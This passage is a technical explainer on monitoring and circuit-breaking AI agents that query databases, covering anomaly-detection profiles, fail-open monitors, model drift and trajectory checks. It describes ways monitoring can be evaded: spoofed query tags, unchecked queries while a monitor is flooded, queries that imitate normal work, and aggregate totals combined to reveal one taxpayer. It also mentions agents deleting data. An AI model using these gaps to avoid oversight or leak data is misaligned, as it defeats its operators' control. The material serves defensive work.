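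If the company has to keep a shared pool, the tool can tag each query with a comment, which the database ignores when it runs the query:

`SELECT body, status FROM tickets WHERE id = 48213 /* agent='support-07', task='48213' */;`

PlanetScale's *Database Traffic Control™* describes a service for PostgreSQL that reads such tags. An administrator can limit the processor share, running time and number of simultaneous queries for a tag, a role or an application. The service either reports or blocks queries that exceed a limit. It can keep a separate budget for each value of a tag, and PlanetScale says the default memory has room for about 600 budgets, enough for one per agent in most companies.

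Tags are weaker evidence than roles, because a sender has to log in to use a role but can write anything in a comment. An agent that writes its own SQL could copy another agent's tag, so the tool has to remove the agent's comments before it adds the real tag. If the tags are reliable, even a proxy can compare the ticket in the task with the ticket in the query.

### A separate guard for the infrastructure API

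A guard against calls like the one that deleted PocketOS's database has to run on the cloud provider's side or in a gateway that the agent cannot bypass.

AWS's *Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends GuardDuty, a service that checks API call records for unusual patterns, such as a role that suddenly calls services in an unfamiliar region. An alert can start a program that attaches a deny-all rule to the role. AWS expects this to isolate an agent within minutes. That may be soon enough to stop an agent that is creating hundreds of servers, but an agent can delete a volume with one request, so preventing such deletions has to depend mainly on permissions. The support agent's cloud credentials should not allow it to delete databases, volumes or backups. Where credentials do allow deletion, a delay like Railway's can help protect the data.

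The company also needs to record which cloud credentials belong to which database role. If `support_agent_07` trips the query monitor, the breaker can then block that copy's access to the API before it tries another route.

### When the monitor fails

An inline monitor can crash, lose its network connection or fall behind. The company has to decide in advance whether queries then pass unchecked (failing open) or stop (failing closed).

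Guardium fails open by default. According to IBM's *Linux-Unix*, S-TAP normally waits two seconds for a verdict and then follows a setting that is normally 0. A companion page, IBM's *Linux-UNIX*, defines 0 as doing nothing and 1 as blocking the connection. If the system that gives the verdicts were down, each of the support agent's four queries could wait two seconds before passing, adding eight seconds to a ticket. Failing open is also risky during a flood of queries, because if the flood slows the monitor past its time limit, the queries that follow go through unchecked.

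Failing closed avoids this, but a fault in the monitor then interrupts the service. A broken proxy also interrupts the service if the database rejects all other connections. Oracle lets companies run two or more proxies at once and spread the traffic between them, so that one can fail without cutting off the database.

When log-based monitoring fails, queries usually keep running because they don't wait for the monitor. Aurora's activity stream has a synchronous mode for PostgreSQL that makes a session wait until the record of its activity is safely stored, but the session continues if the record can't be stored. AWS sends one notice when records may be missing and another when the stream recovers, and a company could suspend its agents between the two. A feed can also break without a notice, which looks the same as a quiet database. To detect this, the company can run a harmless test query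 every few seconds and raise an alarm if the monitor doesn't receive it.

The company can also choose a different rule for each sender of queries. If the support company's monitor fails, the database can keep accepting the customer website's fixed set of queries while refusing all queries from the agents. The tickets the agents were handling can wait in a queue, and staff can answer the urgent ones.

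## Learning what normal queries look like

A monitor that can attribute each query to an agent still needs a profile to compare the query with. Researchers usually build profiles from a training period in which they assume every query is legitimate. If a faulty copy of the support agent is already reading 600 extra tickets an hour during that period, the profile will include this as normal. A common precaution is to remove the most unusual queries from the training log first. Kamra and colleagues did not do this in their experiments, and point out that this filtering can miss malicious queries and remove legitimate ones.

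### What a profile can record

*Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)*, a 2020 survey by Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan, sorts query features into three groups: the query's text, the data it returns, and its context, such as the time and the sender's location. A monitor that examines several queries can also record their frequency and order.

| What the profile records | Normal for one copy of the support agent | A departure it could reveal |
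|---|---|---|
| Structure | Reads `body` and `status` from `tickets` | Reads payment details |
| Data returned | One row per lookup | Two million rows |
| Context | Connects from the company's server | Connects from a developer's laptop |
| Frequency | 120 queries an hour | 720 queries an hour |
| Order | Ticket, customer, update, history | One ticket after another |

Context is rarely enough by itself. Khan and colleagues describe a method that links data to the circumstances in which people normally retrieve it. A morning query from London, for example, should return human resources records. They object that an intruder can easily imitate the context, and they find it more useful when combined with the query's text or results. Context also reveals little about an agent that works day and night from one server.

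### A query as a five-part record

Kamra and colleagues turn each query into a record with five parts: the command, the tables it reads, the columns it reads, the tables in its condition and the columns in its condition. Suppose the support database has only two tables, `tickets` with the columns `id`, `customer_id`, `body` and `status`, and `customers` with `id`, `name`, `address` and `card_number`. The agent sends its usual query:

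`SELECT body, status FROM tickets WHERE id = 48213;`

In the record, 1 means that the query uses a table or column and 0 means that it doesn't.

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `SELECT` | The query reads data |
| Tables read | 1, 0 | `tickets` but not `customers` |
| Columns read | [0, 0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 0, 0] | `body` and `status` |
| Tables in the condition | 1, 0 | `tickets` but not `customers` |
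| Columns in the condition | [1, 0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0, 0] | `id` |

For an `INSERT`, the table and columns written take the place of those read.

This is the most detailed of three versions that Kamra and colleagues tested. The medium version counts the columns used in each table. The coarse version keeps only the totals, which for the ticket lookup are one table and two columns read, and one table and one column in the condition. A query that reads a customer's name and card number by `id` has the same totals, so the coarse version cannot distinguish it from the ticket lookup.

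All three versions leave out the ticket number and the equals sign, so `id = 48213` produces the same record as `id > 0`, which matches every ticket.

### Assigning a query to a role

The detector then estimates which role was most likely to send the query. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that gives each role a score:

**score = p(role) × p(command | role) × p(columns read | role) × p(columns in the condition | role)**

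Here p(role) is the role's share of all queries in the training log, and p(command | role) is the share of that role's queries that use the command. The last two factors appear once for each table, so a database with two tables has six factors. The detector predicts the role with the highest score and raises an alarm if a different role sent the query.

Suppose the training log contains 1,000 queries. The support agent sent 800 of them: 400 ticket lookups, 200 customer lookups and 200 updates to a ticket's status, all by `id`. Eight of the customer lookups read only the card number. A billing agent sent the other 200 queries, all to the `customers` table: 160 `SELECT` queries and 40 updates. It used only `id` in the condition of 160 queries, and 100 of these read only the card number. Now the support agent sends this:

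`SELECT card_number FROM customers WHERE id = 7305;`

| Factor | `support_agent` | `billing_agent` |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training log | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Command is `SELECT` | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| No column read or written in `tickets` | 0.25 | 1 |
| Only `card_number` read from `customers` | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| No condition on `tickets` | 0.25 | 1 |
| Only `id` in the condition on `customers` | 0.25 | 0.8 |
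| **Score** | **0.00009** | **0.064** |

The billing agent's score is about 680 times as high, so the detector predicts `billing_agent`. The query came from `support_agent`, and the mismatch raises an alarm.

The method is called naive because it treats the factors as independent, which they are not in this example. The three factors of 0.25 in the support agent's column all reflect the fact that a quarter of its queries concern customers, so the score counts that fact three times. The training log contains 100 queries of exactly this form from the billing agent and eight from the support agent, so the true ratio is about 12, not 680. Both ratios lead to the same prediction, and as Kamra and colleagues note, the classifier is right as long as the correct role ranks first, however poor the probabilities are. But a breaker that based the severity of its response on the size of the score could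 get the severity badly wrong.

The classifier also needs a way to handle events missing from the training log. If the support agent had never read a card number on its own, that factor would be zero, and so would the whole score, whatever the other factors were. Kamra and colleagues avoid this by adjusting each probability:

**p = (n + m × f) / (N + m)**

N is the number of queries the role sent, n is the number of those with the feature, and f is the feature's share of the whole log. The constant m, which is set to 100, determines how much weight f receives. If the support agent sent no queries with the feature and the billing agent sent 100, the factor becomes (0 + 100 × 0.1) / (800 + 100), or about 0.011. The worked example omits this adjustment.

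The rule can flag a query that is normal for the sender because the query is even more normal for somebody else, which is a problem for a kill switch. The eight card lookups in the training log were legitimate. At one such lookup per hundred queries, the twenty support agents would raise 24 false alarms an hour in their normal work.

The detector can also miss a query that is abnormal for every role, if the query fits the sender's role best. Suppose the support agent sends `SELECT body, status FROM tickets;`, which returns the whole table. The query scores 0.042 for the support role, a third of the score for a normal ticket lookup. It scores far lower for the billing role, because the billing agent never reads tickets. The detector therefore predicts `support_agent` and raises no alarm.

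### Published error rates

Kamra and colleagues tested the method on 8,368 real queries that eight applications had sent to a Microsoft SQL Server database with 130 tables and 1,201 columns. More than 90 percent were `SELECT` queries, and none deleted data. The log had no information about roles, so the researchers treated each application as a role. They created abnormal queries by changing the role label on normal ones, as if one application had sent another's query.

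| Record | Abnormal queries missed | Normal queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Medium | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| Detailed | 2.4% | 17.9% |

Even at the lowest false alarm rate, 17.1 percent, the support agents' 2,400 queries an hour would produce about 410 false alarms an hour. If these were spread at random, more than half of all tickets would include at least one flagged query. Kamra and colleagues call the rate concerning and suggest that the large number of columns, or something particular to this dataset, may explain it.

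The test measures how well the method distinguishes the applications, so the low rate of missed queries provides little evidence about queries that none of them would send. The detector misses a relabelled query only if it predicts the false label. If the researchers picked that label at random from the seven other applications, a classifier that assigns 17.1 percent of queries to the wrong application would predict the false label in about a seventh of its errors, or for 2.4 percent of all queries. This matches the published figure.

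Where a database has no roles, a separate profile for each user can work badly. According to Kamra and colleagues, profiles of very active users fit the training data too closely and cause false alarms, while profiles of inactive users are too general and miss abnormal queries. They therefore grouped similar queries into clusters and assigned each user to the cluster that held most of that user's queries. They then tried two detectors. One treated the clusters as roles and applied naive Bayes. The other flagged queries that lay unusually far from the centre of the user's cluster. In this second test they computed

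**Z = 0.6745 × (d − median distance) / MAD**

where d is the query's distance from the centre and MAD is the median amount by which the distances differ from their own median. A query counted as abnormal if Z was above 1.5 or below −1.5.

The distance test performed poorly on relabelled queries because each was normal for somebody. When the researchers instead generated abnormal queries at random, the test missed fewer of them as the users' habits became more specific. A kill switch probably needs both kinds of detector, since an agent may send another role's queries or queries that nobody normally sends.

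### Profiling the data that queries return

Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues object in *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems* that the text of a query is a poor guide to what its sender wants. They compare a query for products that cost exactly 100 and weigh more than 80 with one for products that cost more than 100 and weigh exactly 80. Both use the same command, tables and columns, so they have the same five-part record, but they return entirely different products. Conversely, adding a condition that the product's name not be empty changes the record without changing the result, as long as every product has a name.

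A profile could also record the comparison operators. But SQL allows many ways to write the same request, and checking whether two queries are equivalent is computationally hard even for simple queries. When queries include negation, no general procedure can decide whether they are equivalent.

Mathew and colleagues profile the results instead. For each numeric column, they record the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the values returned. For every other column, they record the total number of values and the number of distinct values. The summary is the same length whether the query returns one row or a million. A normal ticket lookup returns one `body` and one `status`. With `id > 0` as the condition, it returns two million of each, which is clearly abnormal.

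They tested this on a web application for graduate admissions, in which department chairs, faculty and staff sent queries to a PostgreSQL database. In the first test, the detector had to decide which of two roles had sent a query. They trained it on 1,000 queries and tested it on 300. With the best algorithm in each comparison, the detector identified 96 to 100 percent of the roles correctly from the result summaries and 88 to 96 percent from the five-part records. The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the choice between summaries and records. With naive Bayes, the detector distinguished chairs from staff 95.5 percent of the time using the detailed five-part record, but only 60.5 percent of the time using the full result summary.

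In the second test, the researchers addressed the objection directly by making small changes to normal queries, such as replacing `AND` with `OR`, that kept the text similar but changed the results. One detector measured the distance between a query's summary and the centre of the normal summaries. The other checked each statistic separately for values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

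| Profile and detector | Altered queries detected | Normal queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five-part record (medium), distance | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| All rows, distance | 83.9% | 10.5% |
| First 20 rows, distance | 12% | 3.9% |
| All rows, separate statistics | 87% | 22.6% |
| First 20 rows, separate statistics | 87% | 26% |
| First 5 rows, separate statistics | 12.9% | 23.8% |

The gap between text and results is large, but the researchers chose changes that barely show up in a five-part record. The test confirms that such queries exist and that result profiles can detect them, but it doesn't show how common they are. False alarms are also a serious problem, since the detectors that found 87 percent of the altered queries flagged about a quarter of the normal ones.

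Changing data is also a problem for result profiles, because Mathew and colleagues assume that the database is static. In a support database, the number of tickets and the highest ticket number rise all day, so a profile that includes them soon goes out of date. The researchers suggest rerunning old legitimate queries and retraining on the new results, or limiting the profile to columns that rarely change, such as dates of birth.

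Two queries can also return identical results from different data. *Data Provenance Aggregation and Structural Descriptors for Query-Template Identification* (Pintor, Costa and Moreira, 2026) includes an example in which two queries both return the word "Open", but from different customers' orders. Similarly, a support agent that looks up the wrong person's ticket could get the same result as it would from the right one. Pintor and colleagues profile queries by the rows that contributed to the result. In a test on 12,500 queries from a standard benchmark, they could identify the template behind a query from those rows alone. They did not test whether the method detects intruders.

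### The time it takes to see results

Unlike a profile of query text, a profile of results requires the database to compute at least some rows before the monitor can judge the query. Mathew and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an application's queries have to run anyway and that a separate machine can compute the statistics. This is true of legitimate queries, but a harmful query makes the database do work that a text check might have prevented, and the agent may receive rows before the monitor reaches a decision unless a proxy holds them back.

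Their shortcut is to examine only the first rows of a query's result. A database often produces rows one after another, so a monitor can compute the statistics from the first 20 and stop the query if they are abnormal. At 5,000 rows a second, the first 20 take four milliseconds. The separate statistics worked as well with 20 rows as with all of them, but the distance measure failed, partly because many queries sorted their results, so the first rows were not typical of the rest. Sorting can also cancel the time saved, because the database may have to process the whole table before returning the first row.

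The shortcut could be even simpler for the support agent. If a lookup normally returns one ticket, a second row already departs from the profile. An agent that compiles monthly reports would be harder to judge, because the first 20 rows of a normal report may look just like the first 20 rows of a complete copy of the data.

None of this helps with commands that change data, because their result is the change itself. For these commands, the monitor has to check the number of affected rows before the commit or estimate it before execution.

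*DBSAFE*, a system described by Sallam, Bertino and colleagues (2015), uses the row estimates that the database makes when it plans a query. For each table, it classes the estimate as small (up to about a third of the table), medium (between one and two thirds) or large. It adds these sizes to the profile, so it can assess the volume of data before the query runs. If an agent that normally reads one ticket requested all two million, the size would change from small to large, but a request for 600,000 would still count as small. Sallam and colleagues say that other divisions are possible, and such an agent would need much finer ones.

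Researchers tested DBSAFE in 2014 on a copy of a government medical database filled with artificial data. One team did normal work while a few of its members secretly tried to steal records. A second team, which was trying to detect the thefts, recognised none of the attempts without DBSAFE. Detection improved greatly when the team used it, but the naive Bayes version also flagged about 32 percent of normal queries when its warnings about unfamiliar columns counted as alarms. A stricter version, which accepted only features already recorded for the role, flagged about 70 percent.

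The researchers traced the false alarms to incomplete training data, and experiments with artificial data showed how uneven logs cause them. When one role had less than a tenth as many training queries as the busiest role, and the roles shared more than a tenth of their queries, the classifier always flagged the less busy role. A company could easily have this problem when it adds a new agent alongside one that has worked for a year.

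### Language models as profiles

Counting tables and columns discards much of a query's text. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for SQL Behavior-Based Database Intrusion Detection* (2025), Shlezinger, Akirav and colleagues from Huawei and Tsinghua University tried to use the full text. Their detector has two tiers, one for queries that no normal user sends and one for queries that look like a different user's.

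The tier for unfamiliar queries uses DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained further on SQL. It converts each query into 768 numbers, and similar queries get similar numbers. Three detectors then measure how far a new query is from the normal ones. Two of them compress the numbers and try to reconstruct them, which they do less accurately for unfamiliar queries. The third draws a boundary around the normal queries. The anomaly score is the average of the three results. The researchers gave `DROP TABLE` as an example of a query that should score highly.

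The tier for known queries estimates the probability that each user sent the query. As in naive Bayes, it raises an alarm if another user ranks above the right one. It also raises an alarm if the right user ranks first but with a probability below that user's limit. The limit is the lowest probability among the user's validation queries for which the user ranked first. One user in the study had a limit of 0.868, so a query that matched this user with a probability of 0.80 would raise an alarm.

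The researchers generated two sets of queries. One came from a simulated database with nine tables and three groups of users: human resources, finance and database administrators. Each group had about 100 distinct queries, which averaged 12 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). The other came from a customer management system with three groups and about 500 distinct queries per user. These averaged 200 tokens, and some reached 1,900.

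They compared six models by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of queries assigned to a user that really came from that user) and recall (the share of a user's queries that the model assigned correctly). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect model scores 1. The columns show scores for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Model | Short queries, 7K | Short queries, 17K | Long queries, 60K | Long queries, 660K |
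|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| DistilBERT | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| BERT | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Bi-LSTM | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

SetFit, a method for training text classifiers with few labelled examples, did best on the largest sets. LLaMA, the type of model closest to today's chatbots, needed more data than the smaller BERT models. The study doesn't explain what was counted to get the training sizes. The figure of 660,000 queries is hard to reconcile with about 500 distinct ones per user, especially since the researchers removed duplicates.

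The scores are high, but they may not hold in live use, because the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of queries from each user. In a real company, a busy agent may send a thousand times as many queries as a quiet one, and the DBSAFE experiments suggest that this imbalance can ruin the results for the quiet agent.

Removing duplicates creates a different problem, because each distinct query counts once in the score, however often an agent sends it. Suppose a model misjudges only one of 500 distinct queries. Its F1 score will be the same whether that query is one that somebody sends once a year or the ticket lookup, which would cause 600 false alarms an hour across the twenty support agents.

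The researchers also replaced every value in the queries with a question mark. This prevents the models from treating each ticket number as something new, but it also makes `id > 0` and `id > 2000000` look identical. In a table of two million tickets numbered from 1, the first returns every ticket and the second returns none. Mathew and colleagues' objection therefore applies to language models too.

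For the tier that looks for unfamiliar queries, the study provides graphs but no detection or false-alarm rates. The graphs show a clear difference between the average scores of normal and abnormal queries, but a company could not use them to work out how many harmful queries would pass or how often the breaker would interrupt legitimate work. The false-alarm rate is especially important because real attacks are rare.

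An administrator may also find the alarms hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues distinguish profiles that a person can read from those that only classify a query as normal or abnormal. With a five-part record, the administrator can see that a support agent read `card_number`, but a distance between two lists of 768 numbers doesn't show which part of the query was unusual.

### When each query looks normal

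An intruder whose queries resemble a role's usual work may score as normal, whichever features the profile uses. Mathew and colleagues consider this less serious for result profiles, arguing that an intruder would gain little from results statistically similar to those the account normally retrieves. This is reasonable for bulk copying, since a result with two million rows differs clearly from a result with one. It is less convincing for personal records, because a stranger's address has much the same statistics as a customer's. Small thefts also add up, and scoring each query separately does not detect the total.

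Khan and colleagues compared eleven methods in their 2020 survey, and most have this limitation because they check each query separately. Only three examine queries together, all from Khan's own research group. One of these records short runs of consecutive queries. The support agent normally looks up a ticket, looks up the customer, updates the ticket and adds a line to the history, then starts again with the next ticket. A profile of pairs would contain ticket–customer, customer–update, update–history and history–ticket. A faulty copy that reads one ticket after another produces the pair ticket–ticket, which is not in the profile, even though each query is normal on its own. However, this works only if the monitor can tell which of the twenty copies sent each query, since two consecutive ticket lookups in a shared log may come from different copies working normally.

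Another of the three methods counts how often users access each record. It can also detect missing activity, such as a nurse's skipped daily check on a patient. In *Detection of Temporal Insider Threats to Relational Databases*, Sallam and Bertino (2017) note that earlier real-time detectors considered what users accessed and how much, but could not track how often. They designed profiles of access frequency to track this and reported good results on a standard benchmark. Frequency may be the most useful feature for detecting the faulty support agent, whose individual queries are all ordinary.

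Later research has only partly moved away from single queries. In *Unsupervised Contextual Anomaly Detection for Database Systems*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2022) detect anomalies in context with an attention mechanism, the technique language models use to relate the parts of a text to one another. But three years later, Shlezinger and colleagues returned to scoring queries one at a time. They argue that existing methods often label a whole sequence as abnormal when most of its operations are normal, which leaves the administrator to find the harmful one. This matters less for a circuit breaker, which can stop the agent without identifying the exact query. Delay is a bigger problem, because a sequence becomes abnormal only after several queries, and by then the database may have executed the harmful one.

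## Why AI agents make normal behaviour harder to define

Every profile of normal queries depends on repeated patterns. An application sends the same forms of query every day, so a few days of logs contain nearly all of them. An agent that writes its own SQL composes new queries for each task. In *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*, Giurgiu and Nidd (2025) contrast the predictable work that engineers designed databases to handle with the work of agents, whose next query depends on the result of the last one.

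Their example is an agent at a logistics company that looks for unusual delivery delays without knowing how the database is organised. It searches for tables with names like "delivery", reads five rows of a table called `shipments`, and infers that two of the columns are times. It then guesses that the difference between them is the delay and tests this with a query. If the result shows nothing unusual, it may try another table, so nobody could have listed its queries in advance.

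The support agent is closer to an application, because every ticket needs the same four queries. Suppose the company adds a reporting agent that uses the same database to answer managers' questions. One manager asks which customers complain most often, and the next asks how many complaints mention refunds. The two tasks may not share any queries.

### What agents send to a database

In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) measured this behaviour at the University of California, Berkeley. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks, each requiring data from two databases, and had it attempt each twice. About half of the 44 attempts were correct. The researchers labelled every action by hand, then repeated the experiment with hints, such as which column held the relevant information.

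| Average per attempt | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring specific columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Attempting part of the query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Attempting the entire query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All SQL queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

More than half of the queries explored the database. Table exploration mostly came first, but every kind of query appeared throughout the attempts. The hints cut the total number of queries by 18 percent but hardly changed the share that explored the database.

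Liu and colleagues also write that a single agent can theoretically issue hundreds or thousands of requests a second. They support this with a link to a page on AI performance by the chipmaker Nvidia. Their own experiment counted queries per task, regardless of speed. A frequency limit based on the theoretical rate would be far too high for an agent that needs about a dozen queries for a whole task.

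Newer models also explore. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested three of them five times on each of 104 tasks, all of which required at least two databases. The agents normally received a description of the tables and hints about faults in the data, but the researchers also ran the tasks without either.

| Model | Database queries per task | Highest average for one task | Exploratory share of tool calls | Same share without description or hints |
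|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 38.5 | 39% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 51% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 33.4 | 22% | 41% |

These counts look slightly lower than o3's, but the two studies counted differently. For Claude and GPT-5.5, Ma and colleagues counted a script as one database query if it only queried databases, and as a Python program otherwise. GPT-5.5 often wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and combined the results, so it may have sent many more SQL statements than its count suggests.

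The agents made several tool calls at once in fewer than 10 percent of their turns. In those turns, GPT-5.5 sometimes made up to 16 calls and Gemini up to 100. A single burst like this is far from a sustained rate of thousands a second, but it could still trip a breaker designed for one query at a time. All the tasks were read-only, so the study provides no evidence about agents that change data.

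Agents' queries often share parts even when the whole queries differ. Liu and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, make 50 independent attempts at each problem in a standard benchmark, then broke the resulting queries into parts, such as reading one table or joining two. Often, less than 10 to 20 percent of the parts were distinct. A profile of normal behaviour based on parts might therefore be more reliable than one based on whole queries, at least for recurring tasks. A new question about tables the agent has never used would still produce new parts.

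### Exploration looks like an intruder's search

To find out which customers complain most often, the reporting agent might send these four queries:

| Query | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| `SELECT table_name FROM information_schema.tables;` | Which tables exist |
| `SELECT * FROM tickets LIMIT 5;` | What a ticket looks like |
| `SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 5;` | What a customer record looks like |
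| `SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*) FROM tickets GROUP BY customer_id;` | How many complaints each customer has made |

An intruder looking for payment details could run the same first three queries as the agent and differ only at the fourth. If the monitor treats the first three as a warning, it will stop the agent in the middle of ordinary work. If it ignores them, the first clear sign of an intruder may be the query that copies every card number. The agent's third query also returned five customers' card numbers, which the agent did not need.

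Some agents have to search broadly to do their work. *DSABench* (2026) is a test in which the agent has to work out which databases a request requires. The agent has 66 candidates to choose from on average and needs about three. A person who opened dozens of unfamiliar databases to answer one question would alarm most security teams. On a sample of 75 questions in *AgentSM* (2026), a study of agents that turn questions into SQL, a standard coding agent spent most of its steps analysing how the data was organised.

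Some warning signs remain useful. For example, the attacker that Sysdig described tested whether the database could read and write files on the server, which a reporting agent has no reason to do.

A company can also reduce the exploration by telling the agent what the database contains. When Ma and colleagues removed the descriptions and hints, the agents made three to nine more tool calls per task. Even with full descriptions, between 22 and 51 percent of their calls were exploratory, so the monitor would still have to accept some exploration as normal. The sample rows are easier to deal with, because the company can withdraw the reporting role's permission to read `card_number` and the agent can then explore without seeing card numbers.

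### When the model changes

A profile of an agent also describes the model behind it and the prompt and tools the model had during training. If the company changes any of these, the agent's queries can change even if its task stays the same.

In the 2026 measurements, the three models sent similar numbers of database queries on average, but the highest average for a single task was 38.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with GPT-5.5. If a company builds a profile with GPT-5.5, allows 20 queries per task and then switches to Claude, the breaker will trip on difficult but legitimate tasks. If it switches from Claude to GPT-5.5 and keeps a limit of 45, a faulty agent can send 30 unnecessary queries without exceeding it. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Without descriptions and hints, Gemini's exploratory calls rose from 6.9 to 14.5 per task.

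The order and number of an agent's tool calls can both vary. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes an agent that usually lists all the tables, writes a query, has a tool check it and then runs it. The agent may repeat or skip some of these steps, depending on which model controls it.

A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the company using it may not know that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed. Evidence about SQL is thinner. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and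 failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed the model without notice, but a model can also give different answers to the same prompt by chance.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple way to measure such changes. The company keeps a fixed set of requests, runs both versions of the system on them and computes

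**D = the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different outcomes**

In *RADE*, the outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. For a kill switch, the outcome could be whether the breaker would have tripped. If the company replays 500 recorded tasks on a copy of its database and the breaker's decision differs on 60 of them, D is 60/500, or 0.12.

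Some of that difference is chance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time when asked again. The company should run the old version twice as well. If the two runs differ on 25 tasks, chance alone gives a D of 0.05, and the new model probably accounts for most of the rest. As *RADE* points out, a difference may be an improvement, so somebody has to inspect the tasks that changed. D also misses changes that don't affect the outcome. An agent could start reading twice as many tables without causing any extra trips, so the company should also compare the queries.

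*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends that when the model version changes, the company suspend the agent, discard the old profile, build a new one and let the agent return only after it passes validation. Otherwise, the monitor may raise false alarms or create a false sense of security. Suspending the agent would interrupt a support desk every time the model changed. The company could avoid most of this disruption by building the new profile on a copy of the database while the old model keeps working, if the provider still offers the old model.

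### Permitted queries that add up

A profile can be up to date and every query can be normal, and an agent may still disclose something it should not. *Data Agents Under Attack* illustrates this with a tax database in which one region, North, has a single taxpayer. The agent may report totals but not what any individual paid. Suppose the database covers 900 people:

`SELECT SUM(tax) FROM taxpayers;`

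This returns 9,412,600. The second query leaves out one region:

`SELECT SUM(tax) FROM taxpayers WHERE region <> 'North';`

This returns 9,371,200. The difference is 41,400, which is exactly what the taxpayer in North paid.

Each query returns one number, violates no permissions and looks like an ordinary report request. The common safeguard of blocking totals for small groups does not help either. If the minimum is ten people, both queries pass because they cover 900 and 899 people.

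The monitor has to compare each query with the ones before it. It could record which taxpayers each total covers and refuse a new total if its group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people. This would block the second query, but an agent could get the same answer from three totals. Adding the total for men to the total for women and subtracting the total for everyone outside North again gives 41,400, although no two of the three groups are nearly the same. The monitor would therefore have to check combinations of totals, and after 20 answers there are more than a million.

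*Data Agents Under Attack* concludes that leakage depends on the whole session, so a secure system has to track everything it has released. But a session may be too short a period, because a person can ask for two related totals on different days or from two copies of the agent. The system should therefore track what each person has received across sessions and copies. An agent can also split one broad request into several permitted queries and combine the results itself, and the person who asked may never know.

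A limit on the total amount disclosed, like the budget in Wu's gateway, slows this process down. The company could also add a small random amount to each total, a method known as differential privacy. An error about as large as one person's tax would hide the difference between the two totals while changing each by roughly half a percent. The company would still have to limit repeated queries, because the agent could average many answers to cancel out the errors. With either method, the check must run before the database returns the second total.

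### Judging the whole sequence

When single queries reveal little, a monitor can judge everything the agent has done so far in a task. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking the sequence of actions periodically and halting the agent before its next step if something is wrong. The agent can then return to the faulty step instead of restarting the task.

How well the monitor detects abnormal behaviour depends heavily on how it combines the agent's steps. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first tried averaging them, the way language-model profiles turn a query into a list of numbers. The F1 score stayed below 0.70 because one abnormal step barely changes the average of many normal ones. Comparing the sequence with the agent's task raised the score to about 0.82, but this method ignored the order of the steps and worked poorly when their format changed.

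*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses the order of an agent's tool calls. The detector needs only a record of those calls, which a gateway can collect without access to the model's prompts or reasoning. From normal records, it learns which tools follow which and arranges them in levels. It then splits each sequence into short units and has a language model summarise the conditions under which each unit normally occurs.

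One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It normally looks up the symptoms, analyses the description and then contacts a department. If it contacts a department before looking up the symptoms, the sequence fails a structural check. If it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order is normal but the sequence fails a semantic check because the symptoms don't match the department.

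The researchers tested this agent and another that handles a car manufacturer's purchase requests. For each, they generated 1,300 normal sequences and 300 abnormal ones. They compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the sequences without its rules. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
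| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

TraceAegis improved every model. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 sequences that the company's testers had tampered with. In one, the agent wrote its report before the check that the report was supposed to describe.

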